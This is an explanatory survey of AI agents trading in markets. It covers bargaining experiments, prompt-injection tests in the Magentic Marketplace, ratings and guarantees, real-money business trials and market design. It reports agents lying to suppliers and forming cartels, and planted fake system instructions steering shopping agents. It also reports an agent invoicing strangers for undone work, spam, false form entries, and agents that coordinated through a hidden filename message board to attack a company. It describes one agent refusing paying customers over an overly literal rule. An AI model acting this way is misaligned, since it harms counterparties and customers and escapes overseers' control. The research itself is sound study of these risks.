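In the Vending-Bench Arena, some agents got lower prices by lying to suppliers. An agent can also gain at another's expense without lying, because it bargains better or knows more. In a 2025 experiment, people whose agents ran on a weaker model got worse prices, but they rated their deals just as fair as everyone else rated theirs.

### Bargaining, information and manipulation

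Suppose one agent is selling a used laptop and another wants to buy it. The seller's owner would accept as little as $300, and the buyer's owner would pay up to $500. Any price in between leaves both owners better off by a combined $200, so the agents are bargaining over how to split that $200 gain.

The seller's agent might simply bargain better. By opening at $480 and conceding slowly, it might get $430 where another agent would get $380. Or it might have better information. If it learns that the buyer's limit is $500, it can ask for $490 and refuse to move. Or it might manipulate the buyer's agent, which means getting it to decide on some basis other than what the deal is worth to the buyer. For example, it could put a sentence in the laptop's description that looks like an order from the buyer to pay any price.

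Skill and information normally affect only how the agents divide the $200, because the buyer's agent can still refuse to pay more than $500. A manipulated buyer's agent might pay $600. But a bad deal doesn't prove manipulation, since agents also make mistakes on their own. In one of the bargaining games in *Who Should Know What?*, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept an offer worse than no deal in 8.9% of negotiations when it had no information about the other side.

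A seller that knows its laptop is faulty has better information than the buyer. If the seller advertises the laptop as working, it also manipulates the buyer, because the buyer's agent will reason correctly about the offer but from a false premise.

### An office market with two models

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office in December 2025. Each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then advertised goods, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting the employees.

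Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants didn't know which until they had answered a survey. In that market, the agents made 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, for just over $4,000 in total, and the owners then met to exchange the goods.

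Because chance decided who got which model, differences between the two groups are unlikely to come from the owners or their belongings:

| | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

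The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the model made no difference. The effect on the chance of a sale falls just short of significance at the usual threshold of 0.05. The price estimates use all 782 deals from the four markets and compare sales of the same item in different markets.

The average price was $20.05 and the median was $12, so these gaps are a substantial part of a typical sale. The average participant in the real market made 5.4 deals. At roughly $2.50 a deal, a weaker agent would have cost that person about $14 in a week, not counting any deals it missed.

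Skill at haggling may not explain all of Opus's advantage. Anthropic points out that the agents chose whom to deal with, so Opus may have found better opportunities, in which case the estimates overstate its advantage on price. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced slightly less than a quarter of the 782 deals, so the two extra deals don't mean that stronger models create more trade. In the mixed markets, Opus agents may have won deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. Anthropic sells both models, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that the stronger one gets better prices.

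### One bicycle, sold for $38 and $65

One participant asked for an agent that would talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. In an all-Opus market, this agent advertised for a bicycle and said it could spend up to $100. Another Opus agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike that needed repairs for around $75. The cowboy agent pleaded poverty and offered $55. The seller suggested splitting the difference at $65, and the cowboy agent accepted.

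In another copy of the market, a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. If the bike was worth $100 to the buyer and the seller would have taken $30 (an invented figure), the two sales divided the gains like this:

| Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $65 | $35 | $35 | $70 |
| $38 | $8 | $62 | $70 |

The bike sold either way, so the seller's weaker agent didn't reduce the total gain from the trade, but it shifted $27 of that gain from the seller to the buyer. This sale is an extreme case, since the average effect of the seller's model was a tenth as large.

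The buyer's agent also gave away useful information by announcing its budget, but the Opus seller apparently made little use of it. If the seller had opened at $95 and received the same $55 reply, splitting the difference would have given a price of $75. The seller may have stayed close to a price its owner had named in the interview.

### Losses that people didn't notice

After the trading, participants rated individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06, both almost exactly in the middle. People with Opus agents rated their satisfaction with their deals 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the difference wasn't significant.

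The survey also showed participants what their agent had bought and sold in each of the four markets and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. This split is compatible with either no preference or a moderate preference for Opus. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the Opus result for the difference to be statistically significant.

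It isn't surprising that participants didn't notice a few dollars, since the four bundles contained different goods and someone who got a book they really wanted may not care about overpaying by $2. But these participants could at least compare several outcomes. Someone who sends one agent into one market sees a single price and can't tell what a stronger agent would have paid. People can't easily switch to a better agent if they don't know that theirs is costing them money.

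### Tough instructions made little difference

An owner with a weaker model might try to compensate by telling it to bargain hard. Some participants gave such instructions, including one who told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read all the interviews to identify these people, then compared their results with everyone else's.

Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Adjusting for this reduced the gap to about $1, which wasn't significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, a difference also well within the range of chance. Aggressiveness had no significant effect on whether an item sold.

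The cowboy example shows that the agents weren't ignoring their instructions. However, participants chose how their agents should bargain, whereas models were assigned at random, so this comparison is less convincing than the comparison of models. People who ask for a tough agent may differ from others in what they sell or how much they want to sell it. Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies did affect how well their agents performed.

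Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), published in September, reran each of its markets dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in the earlier experiment, the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

### What an agent doesn't know about its owner

One participant in Project Deal ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned. His agent had guessed his taste very accurately but didn't know he already had that snowboard.

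Project Swap measured how well agents knew the tastes of the people they represented. Employees in six Anthropic offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor to try to get everyone a book they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books, and their agent ranked the same ten based on the chat.

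The agent ranked two books in the same order as its owner 61% of the time, or for about 27 of the 45 possible pairs among ten books. Guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation, but the agent could still make many bad trades. If an owner would enjoy a novel more than a history book and the agent believes the reverse, it may bargain skilfully to give up the novel.

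According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. A better negotiator can't fix that, and some of the losses benefit no one, since two agents that have both misread their owners can agree on a swap that leaves both owners worse off.

### Knowing the other side's limit

An agent needs to know its owner's limit so that it can walk away from a bad deal, but an opponent that learns the limit knows how much it can demand. *Who Should Know What?* tested the consequences with ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, and instructed every agent to maximise its own gain.

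In the simplest game, a seller with a private cost and a buyer with a private value take turns proposing a price, and the last message can only accept or reject. When the limit is two messages, the first agent makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer's value is 80, a seller that moves first and knows both figures can ask for 79, and the buyer still gains by accepting.

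GPT-5.1 behaved much like this. When the agents knew only that a profitable price existed, a seller that made the offer kept 68.8% of the gains on average, equivalent to a price of about 67.50 in this example. When both agents knew the exact cost and value, the seller kept 97.3%, equivalent to about 79. When the buyer made the offer instead, the seller's share fell to 0.4%. Knowing the exact figures helped whichever side made the offer, even though both sides knew them.

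Longer conversations usually made the split more even. The researchers scored each price *p* by

4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)²,

where *c* is the seller's cost and *v* is the buyer's value. An equal split scores 1, and a deal that gives everything to one side scores 0. With exact information, GPT-6 Sol's agreements averaged 0.06 when the agents had two messages and 0.83 when they had six, which correspond to splits of roughly 98:2 and 71:29. Grok 4.7 was an exception. Even with six messages, its sellers kept 98.7% of the gains when they started and 17.4% when they didn't.

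Exploiting information can also reduce the agents' combined gain. In another game, two agents swapped two kinds of goods, and some markets gave the second agent more opportunity to increase its own gain at the expense of the total. When GPT-6 Sol's agents learned each other's exact values, rather than only which good the other preferred, the second agent's gain in these markets rose by 11.1% of the maximum available. The first agent's gain fell by 22.5%, about twice as much.

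Sometimes, though, agents do better with exact information. Both Claude Sonnet 5 agents gained from knowing the exact values because they found better swaps. With ten kinds of goods to trade instead of two, exact information improved results for nine of the ten models and made almost no difference for GPT-6 Sol.

### The advantage of answering first

An agent that bargains poorly and has little information may still win if it is quick. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market that Microsoft built for experiments. Assistant agents shop for customers, and service agents represent restaurants or building contractors. An assistant searches for businesses, asks about their prices and services, receives proposals and pays for one. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

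A customer wants particular items and features, and a purchase that lacks any of them is worth nothing. The customer's gain is therefore

value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the purchase has everything and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $10 on average, it is worth $20 to the customer. Suppose the first restaurant to reply asks $12 and a second asks $9. Taking the first offer yields a gain of $8 and waiting for the second yields $11. If the first restaurant lacks the live music that the customer asked for, taking its offer loses $12.

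Every model heavily favoured the first proposal, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose it in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues estimate that models chose the first proposal 10 to 30 times as often as later ones. GPT-4.1 was the most open to alternatives in the contractor market, but it still chose the first proposal 60% of the time, 4.5 times as often as the third (13.3%).

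When the researchers varied the order of identical businesses in the search results, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose all three positions about equally often, so they had no general preference for whatever came first. Their weakness was accepting the first offer without waiting for others. When offers are equally good, taking the first is harmless and saves time, so the selection rates alone don't show how much customers lost.

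In another of the team's experiments, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 when the number of search results rose from three to 100. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have worsened its result. A longer list contains more unsuitable businesses, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that assistants contacted some of these and accepted their early proposals. Assistants using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result when they received only the three best matches.

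A quick reply isn't manipulation in itself, because customers benefit from good service. But a business that discovers that an assistant favours early proposals has a reason to send one before reading the whole request. It would be profiting from how the assistant decides, without lying. Its competitors would have to become faster too, even if customers would prefer lower prices. A market could reduce the problem by collecting proposals for a fixed period and showing them to the assistant together.

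### Fake awards and planted instructions

Businesses in the same study could also put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some of it resembled advertising aimed at people, such as invented restaurant awards, a claim of 50,000 satisfied customers, or a warning about food poisoning at nearby competitors. The rest was prompt injection, text that imitates an instruction to the model. One description appeared to end early and was followed by a fake system instruction telling customers' agents to choose that restaurant. A stronger version imitated an emergency alert and claimed that a rival had closed because of an E. coli outbreak.

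The tactics worked on some models and hardly at all on others:

| Assistant's model | False advertising claims | Prompt injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The strong version worked in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Some effect | Often captured every payment |
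| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Fake awards and popularity claims worked well | Often captured every payment |

Another model, Qwen3-14B, sent few payments to manipulative businesses, but only because it rarely managed to pay anyone.

A model can resist manipulation and still choose poorly between offers. Sonnet 4.5 resisted every manipulative text, but in some conditions it always took the first proposal. Its resistance is limited evidence of safety, because the businesses used only a few texts and never revised the ones that failed. A real seller could try hundreds of versions on the same model and keep whichever sold most. Since many customers' agents may run on that model and behave alike, a text that works on one would probably work on many.

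### Ratings and guarantees

Customer ratings are the usual defence against dishonest sellers. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how well ratings work when agents do both the buying and the selling. Each seller privately chose whether to make good or poor products and how to advertise them. Prices depended only on the advertised quality, and buyers discovered the true quality after paying. They then gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which became public after a delay.

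In some markets, sellers could also attach a guarantee, backed by a deposit. A buyer could challenge a guaranteed product for $1, and received the deposit if the seller had misdescribed it. The seller's profit per item was as follows:

| What the seller does | Profit |
| --- | --- |
| Sells a good product as good | $4 |
| Sells a poor product as poor | $1 |
| Sells a poor product as good | $6 |
| Does the same with a guarantee, and the buyer challenges | −$2 |

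A deceived buyer loses $4. With ratings alone, a seller earns $6 by lying, $2 more than from honest trade in good products, until its reputation suffers. With a guarantee, the seller loses its $8 deposit if a buyer challenges a false claim. If buyers do this with probability *q*, a lying seller earns 6 − 8*q* dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from honest trade once *q* exceeds a quarter.

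With ratings alone, sellers made an average of 45.8 counterfeit sales per run, about 13% of all transactions. When sellers could offer guarantees, which gave honest sellers a way to prove themselves, counterfeit sales fell to 14.0, about 3%. Buyers bought more, and their total gains nearly doubled, from 776 to 1,485. Sellers' profits rose from 1,234 to 1,625.

Lei and colleagues also questioned the sellers about their plans. In the markets with ratings alone, every seller planned to cheat towards the end, when a bad rating could no longer reduce its future sales. Human sellers do something similar, according to a study by Cabral and Hortaçsu that Lei and colleagues cite, which found that negative feedback about eBay sellers rose by 44% before those sellers left the site. About 63% of the simulated sellers also planned to shed a bad reputation by returning under a new identity.

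The sellers' plans are better evidence that they understood the incentives than of how they behaved. Poor products peaked at about 48 in the first round, when no ratings were visible yet, then stayed between 10 and 13 a round, with no surge at the end.

Guarantees worked less well when a price war squeezed sellers' margins. Sellers made 8.0 counterfeit sales per run with guarantees and 9.8 without, a negligible difference given how much the runs varied. In two other tests, where the pressure came from higher platform fees or from debt, guarantees nearly eliminated counterfeits. Oddly, with ratings alone, sellers cheated far less in all three pressure tests than in the original markets. Sellers could message one another in the pressure tests but not in the original markets, so the messages may have changed their behaviour more than the pressure did, though this is hard to tell from five runs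 per condition.

### Newer models and less friendly markets

Many of these results come from models that are now old. Lei and colleagues used only GPT-4o, which Bansal and colleagues had found easy to manipulate, and Project Deal used the Claude models of late 2025. Later work supports two of the findings. Project Swap again found that the choice of model mattered more than instructions, and *Who Should Know What?* found that newer models can still gain a great deal by moving first. That advantage comes from the rules of the game, whereas the one in Magentic Marketplace came from a buyer's failure to wait. *Who Should Know What?* did not test planted instructions or customer ratings, so it gives no evidence of whether newer models are safer or more vulnerable in those respects.

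Project Deal also took place in an unusually friendly market. The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, and one asked his agent to make sure people thought of him as nice. Anthropic acknowledges that it used a self-selected group and did not make the market especially competitive. Participants had little reason to plant fake instructions in their advertisements, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about manipulation.

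The price gap between the two models is harder to dismiss, because Opus and Haiku agents traded in the same friendly market and were assigned to owners at random. The gap could be larger or smaller in other markets. Agents with ruthless instructions might take more from weaker ones, but owners who expected hard bargaining might set strict price limits, which would protect a weak agent from the worst deals.

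*Who Should Know What?* suggests what happens without the friendliness, since its agents were told to pursue their own gain. Grok 4.7's sellers took nearly everything when they moved first. In Grok's auctions, buyers and sellers achieved only 62% of the possible gains when they knew one another's exact values and costs, compared with 97% when they knew only how the values and costs ranked. With exact information, sellers asked for more, buyers offered less, and trades that would have helped both sides fell through.

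Every participant in Project Deal could both buy and sell, and the weaker agents were assigned at random. If businesses used strong models and their customers used weak ones, the losses would always fall on the customers.

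## Whether tournament results carry over to real markets

Anyone who uses tournaments to predict how agents will behave in real markets has to accept four premises:

1. The tournament behaviour came from incentives in the rules, not from quirks of the entrants.
2. Language-model agents respond to such incentives.
3. Real markets contain similar incentives, and law, reputation and human review do not remove them.
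4. Greater scale and speed do not weaken the effect.

The prediction depends on all four premises, so moderate doubts about each add up to substantial doubt about the prediction. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 41%. Each premise is also more plausible for some kinds of behaviour than for others.

### Did the rules cause the behaviour?

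In 2003, the twenty research teams, rather than their programs, decided to place huge first-day orders. The teams could copy one another between rounds, so the rush could have spread by imitation.

Code revisions between games are unlikely to be the only reason for early ordering, because it could still benefit an agent in the Michigan team's reruns, where nobody revised the code. Heavy early ordering was also a rational response in simulations of the 2004 rules.

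Blocking depended more on individual entrants. Very few teams tried it, although the reruns suggest that it was profitable. A market that has run smoothly for a year may therefore still contain an incentive that nobody has noticed.

People revise their agents between tournament rounds, and companies in real markets do the same when they lose money. Companies may adapt more slowly, because they rarely see their competitors' orders. Language models could speed up adaptation if many agents running on the same model came up with the same idea at once.

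### Do language models respond to the same incentives?

Language-model sellers kept prices high when researchers told them to pursue long-run profit, and several models lied or formed cartels in the Vending-Bench Arena. Other models refused to do so under the same rules, so incentives alone can't explain the behaviour.

Training seems to greatly affect how agents behave. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, writes that Anthropic attributed Claude's misconduct in the Arena to business-specific training and to training in resisting hostile agents. Anderson reports that the misconduct disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8.

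Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still formed some cartels, so "disappeared" is too strong for price-fixing. Opus 4.8 also lost far more money to fraudulent wholesalers than its predecessor did. If the missing training caused that too, a developer may have to trade honesty against resistance to fraud. This trade-off is probably avoidable, because GPT-6 Astra never lied and still had the highest single-player score.

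Models can also respond too weakly to incentives. In the simulated Nepalese town, owners hardly changed their prices when 12 times as many tourists arrived. A model like that is unlikely to start a price war or a cartel, but it also won't correct a shortage.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn that findings about current agents may not hold for later generations. A firm's agent may also change without the firm knowing. Ren and colleagues point out that vendors update the models they host, so the version a firm tested may not be the one it is running.

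However, the incentives usually stay the same when a new model replaces the one tested. Opus 5.5 saved 35 cents a soda by inventing a quote, and its successor would save the same amount by doing so, but only a new test can show whether it would invent one.

### Tests with real money

Hadfield and Koh argue that simulated stakes are less of a problem for AI agents than for people, because researchers can make an agent's stakes in the laboratory mirror those in the real world. A person in an experiment knows that only a few dollars are at risk, while a model can receive the same instructions and messages in both settings. But many models recognise when they are being tested, so they may still behave differently in a tournament than in a real market.

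Simulations can also exaggerate a model's skill. *Profit Mirage*, a study described by Ren and colleagues, tested trading agents on market data from before and after their models' training ended. The agents' Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, fell by 51% to 62% on the later data. The agents had apparently done well on the earlier data partly because their models' training included information about what had happened in the market.

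In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents, each running on a different model, received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue. Email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many emails, so it invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done. The researchers voided all the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam.

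These agents evidently did not hold back even though their actions affected real people. But their instruction was as narrow as the one in the Arena, and we can't infer much about how often such behaviour occurs from a single agent per model.

Andon Labs ran a stricter test in *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that the businesses had bank accounts, debit cards and websites. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours, and all 15 lost money:

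| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 AI-run companies lost money, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. It had concluded that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy, a judgement based more on pessimism than on data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). It also read the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers.

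Fable 5.2 came closer to a working business than its loss suggests. Only 1.7% of the people who clicked on its ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales and $1,640 in revenue, against spending of roughly $1,710. This estimate ignores any extra cost of filling the orders.

The test measures business skill much more than how agents deal with one another. The customers were people, every sale came through Google's advertisements, and the businesses did not need to bargain with one another or share a scarce supplier. Three days is also too short for agreements to form and break down. The losses are therefore not evidence for or against the findings on cartels, blocking or deceptive bargaining.

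The test offers a little evidence about honesty. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date, although Fable 5 had lied in the Arena.

### How much agents trade today

Agents still make a tiny share of purchases. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday 2026. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same period a year earlier. If its total has not changed much, the agents' share was about 0.05%.

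Ndidi Oteh, who runs the marketing business Accenture Song, put agents' share of US purchases on those two days at under 1% and said it could reach 10% next year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*).

Orders placed by AI agents have grown very fast, though from almost nothing. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), by the fraud-prevention company Forter, counted 197 times as many agent orders across Forter's own merchant network as in the previous year's peak season. Meta's Muse, available only since September, placed 53% of agent orders in the last full week of November.

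Very little of this is trade between agents. About 80% of the agent orders Forter saw that week went through ordinary store pages, where the agent fills in the same forms as a human shopper. Most of these purchases were presumably made at a posted price, without bargaining.

Payments through x402, a protocol that lets software buy data or computing from other software, come closer. A program requests something from a server, the server replies with a price, and the program signs a payment in a digital currency. A go-between called a facilitator then sends the payment. According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, these payments are usually well under a dollar.

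Many of them don't involve an agent, because any simple script can follow the same steps. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, tried to separate the two for TRM Labs, a company that analyses blockchain transactions:

| x402 payments, May 2025 to September 2026 | Value |
| --- | --- |
| All payments through known facilitators | $52.7 million |
| Without self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers | $25.6 million |
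| Of those, payer could plausibly be an agent | $1.9 million |
| Of those, payer passes a stricter test | $0.15 million |

A payer counted as a plausible agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also required it to make such payments for months and either appear in a public register of agents or pay more than one seller. These tests may miss some real agents, since an agent that repeatedly pays one service the same price looks like a script.

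In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million, on the main network that x402 uses to see whether the money reached anyone new. In 21% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within groups of linked wallets. The researchers could show that only $187,861 reached a service they could name, though up to $20.3 million may have been independent trade.

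Facilitators pay the network fees, so an operator can make a service look popular by generating millions of payments while paying almost nothing. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $355,583. Some entrants in the market design game did something similar when they matched extra orders to raise their scores. People running scripts may have produced most of the inflated payment activity, so it is better evidence about incentives than about how language models behave.

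Bargaining is almost absent from x402. Ling and colleagues found 259 listings that offered a form of flexible pricing, but 185 of them belonged to one address that had never made or received a payment on that network.

Few studies observe language-model agents trading with one another in a live market. Ren and colleagues mention public arenas where agents trade with real or paper money, but they found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. The claim that real agent markets will have the same incentives as the tournaments is therefore mostly a forecast.

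### Would law, reputation or human review remove the incentives?

A real company would want its agent to obey the law and keep customers as well as make a profit, but it would still have a reason to use a tough negotiator. Hadfield and Koh note that people often gain by delegating to someone less desperate for a deal, and that owners can choose an AI agent's preferences more freely than a human agent's.

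In the earlier laptop example, any price between $300 and $500 left both owners better off. A seller's agent that refuses offers below $450 will do well against an ordinary buyer's agent. If the buyer's owner responds with an agent that refuses to pay more than $350, there is no sale and the owners lose a combined gain of $200. This can happen even when both owners are honest and respect the law.

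Courts should make some misconduct rarer in real markets than in the Arena, which has no courts. A real business that took payment for stock and never delivered it could be sued. Tacit collusion is harder to prosecute because there may be no agreement to prove. Hadfield and Koh cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found evidence that pricing algorithms had reduced competition even though Germany has competition law. Those algorithms weren't language models.

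A victim also has to know whom to sue. Hodge points out that registration is voluntary for owners of x402 agents, that most don't register, and that nobody verifies what the rest declare. An agent that buys from an ordinary store with its owner's payment card is easier to trace.

Reputation can help when traders keep the same identity. In one simulated market, guarantees backed by deposits prevented most counterfeit sales, but when the market had only ratings, many sellers planned to escape a bad reputation by returning under new names.

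Human review is still common in shopping. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. A person who approves each purchase can catch an absurd price or the wrong product, but smaller losses may go unnoticed, as they did in Anthropic's office market.

Human review is impractical for very small payments. Hodge counted 198.9 million x402 payments, worth about 26 cents each on average. Spending ten seconds on each would take more than 550,000 hours. Automatic limits can replace some of that work, but individual payments this small do not trigger many existing controls, which are designed to catch large sums.

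Financial markets have stronger protections. Ren and colleagues explain that EU rules require investment firms to test trading algorithms, monitor them in real time and keep records. But US guidance on managing the risks of financial models, revised in April 2026, does not cover AI agents. Finding the cause of a failure is difficult. In a benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents, the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2%.

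Most tournaments also lack competition from newcomers. Each TAC SCM game had the same six sellers from start to finish, whereas real firms can leave during a glut or enter when prices are high. Entry should limit overcharging, though perhaps less if the newcomers run on the same models as the existing sellers. In Cahyono's small pricing trial, replacement agents started with even higher prices than the colluding agents had charged.

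### Larger and faster markets

A large market could reduce these problems. Undercutting a cartel becomes more tempting as the number of sellers grows, and one agent's mistake hardly affects the price. Hadfield and Koh write that for buyers' mistakes to leave prices undistorted, each buyer must have little influence on prices, and the mistakes must be independent and average out to zero.

The requirement of independence is doubtful when many agents share a model. Suppose *n* agents each misjudge a product's value, with a standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ between any two agents' errors. The variance of their average error is

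σ² × [1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρ].

If each agent's error has a standard deviation of $10 and the errors are independent, the average error of 10,000 agents has a standard deviation of 10 cents. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, that standard deviation is about $4.47, and adding more agents barely reduces it. On Forter's network, three agents (Muse, Grok and ChatGPT) placed 90% of agent orders in the last full week of November. Their users want different things, which should make the agents' choices less alike, but any bias in one of those agents would affect a large share of orders.

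Congestion gets worse with scale. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from hiring. AI has made job applications so easy to send that many firms report receiving several times more than in previous years. Each applicant gains by sending more, but employers then have more to read and each application is less likely to get attention. Anthropic's agents created the same problem when they flooded a job queue.

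Greater speed leaves people less time to intervene. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) compares agent markets with high-frequency share trading. Automated trading is widely thought to have caused the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden, severe fall in share prices. The trading algorithms were much simpler than language models, which suggests that fast feedback between programs can destabilise a real market without any sophisticated strategy.

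Tomašev and colleagues also expect agents to negotiate increasingly often if this gets their owners better deals. People who can afford more computing power might then increase their advantage. This would depend on what each negotiation costs, since haggling a thousand times over a $12 book makes sense only if each attempt is almost free.

A security incident in 2026 shows that agents can reinforce one another's misconduct outside a simulated market. Anderson describes how OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test used filenames as a message board and together attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent justified continuing by saying that its peers were doing it. OpenAI unknowingly cleared the message board, and the agents eventually set it up again.

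That case was unusual because OpenAI had switched off its monitoring and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. Anderson also thinks the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. The agents were seeking test answers rather than profit, so the incident supports the concern about shared failures more than it supports any particular prediction about prices.

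### How to design markets for agents

Tomašev and colleagues want people to design agent markets deliberately, before the markets grow too large to change. They use "sandbox economy" to mean a set of linked markets where agents trade, and "permeability" to mean how far events inside it can affect the economy outside. They suggest limiting permeability with safeguards and perhaps a separate currency, which people could exchange for ordinary money under some human oversight.

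In one of their examples, two personal assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation. The assistant whose user cares less gives way in exchange for a payment from the other in the agents' currency, which it can spend later on something its user wants more. They also propose auctions to share out scarce resources, and digital credentials to help agents decide whom to trust.

A separate currency might stop a crash from spreading, but it would not prevent overcharging or deception inside the market. The assistant in the example could still exaggerate how much its user wants the room to get a larger payment for letting someone else have it. Organisers would need to test the auction's rules against such tactics before using it.

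Anderson puts more weight on the agents and how developers train them. A group can be unsafe even if each member passes its own tests, so evaluators need to test groups as well. Anderson recommends that a monitor run on a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from another model family, so that the same flaw is less likely to affect both.

Anderson warns that agents trained to cooperate may collude, while agents trained to compete may exploit one another. If bad behaviour still brings a high reward, penalising it during training may only teach models to hide it. These concerns about training fit the evidence that models behave differently under the same market rules, but a trader cannot control how a stranger's agent was trained.

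Shahidi and colleagues, who are economists, expect large gains from agents that search, compare and negotiate at very low cost. An agent could request many quotes at once or pursue a small purchase that wouldn't be worth a person's time. Some market designs that had existed only in theory could also become practical with cheaper ways to learn what people want, check identities and enforce promises.

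Congestion could cancel some of the gains from a wider search, and those gains also depend on agents using the wider search well. In the Magentic Marketplace, several models served customers worse when given more search results, though newer models may search better.

Hadfield and Koh raise a problem that easier search would not solve. A company that sells pricing agents to several competitors could profit from making those agents good at keeping prices high. The competitors would then be colluding through their agents without having agreed to do so. Regulators would have to examine the supplier as well as the firms that set the prices.

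A market could combine these proposals by verifying identities, limiting how far losses spread and admitting only agents that had passed group tests. The main practical difficulty would be getting everyone to use such a market. Tomašev and colleagues argue that no single company or government controls how separate an agent economy is, and that without coordination it will probably develop inside the human economy. Forter's figures fit that expectation. Agents placed about 85% of their orders through dedicated protocols in early September 2026, but only 20% by late November, as new agents shopped on ordinary store pages instead.
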